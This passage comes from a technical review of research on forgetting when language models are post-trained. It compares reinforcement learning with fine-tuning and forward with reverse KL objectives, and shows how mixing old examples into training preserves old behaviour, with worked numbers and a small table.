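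Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty forgot less than fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖trained), the divergence of the trained model from the original on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(trained‖base). For the language models, it explained 71%. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

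The image experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning itself protects against forgetting. Many sets of labels were equally correct, and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the one that required the smallest change from the original model. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

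Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. Under the theorem, training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the always-correct model q with the lowest KL(q‖base). To prove it, they treat training as alternating between an I-projection, which removes wrong responses, and a forward projection back onto the model family. The proof assumes that the family is convex, but exponential families, which they give as an example, are generally not convex.

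Ordinary gradient steps can also behave differently from the theorem's idealised procedure, which fully fits the filtered responses in each round. In the example with two correct answers, the closest always-correct model preserves their ratio of 1.5, but under Sinha and colleagues' equation the ratio keeps rising.

### Why the two-mode theory favours reverse KL

These results seem to conflict with the idea that reverse KL drops modes and forward KL covers them. Chen and colleagues investigated this with simulated mixtures in which one mode represents old abilities and another the new task. A single Gaussian lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode when it learned the new one under forward KL, and 0.70 under reverse KL. A model with two components lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the spare component to the new mode and left the old one almost intact.

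In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that fine-tuning on new data alone drives w, the model's weight on the old mode, to zero, even if the model already represents both modes perfectly. When the modes don't overlap, the forward KL is −log(1 − w), which is smallest at w = 0. Reverse KL to a target with a share s of old behaviour is instead smallest at w = s.

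The two objectives have different targets, however. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes this difference: the target is the training data in fine-tuning and the reward-optimal model in reinforcement learning. If we give both directions the same target, they agree about the old mode:

| Target | Best old weight, forward KL | Best old weight, reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
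| New behaviour only | 0 | 0 |
| 80% old and 20% new | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's results imply the forward entry in the second row, since they prove that mixing a share of old examples into the fine-tuning data makes the model keep exactly that share. The theory therefore supports including old behaviour in the target, not reverse KL as such.

Under reverse KL, learning the new mode disturbs an already correct old component less the farther apart the modes are. The pull on the old component shrinks roughly like exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations, so at a distance of 6 the factor is about 0.01. When the modes don't overlap at all, the pull is zero in both directions.

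Reverse KL training can still lose the old mode by chance. If the model rarely produces old behaviour, a batch of its responses may contain none, and the update then resembles training on new behaviour alone. Mixing old examples into the batches makes this less likely, and importance weights keep the average gradient correct. If each response in a batch of 32 has a 10% chance of being an old example, the batch has at most a 3.4% chance of containing no old behaviour.

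The theory places old and new behaviour in a single output distribution, but the experiments measured forgetting on prompts from other tasks, which neither training objective included. Performance on those tasks can change only because all tasks share the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a larger KL on the new task damages the others.
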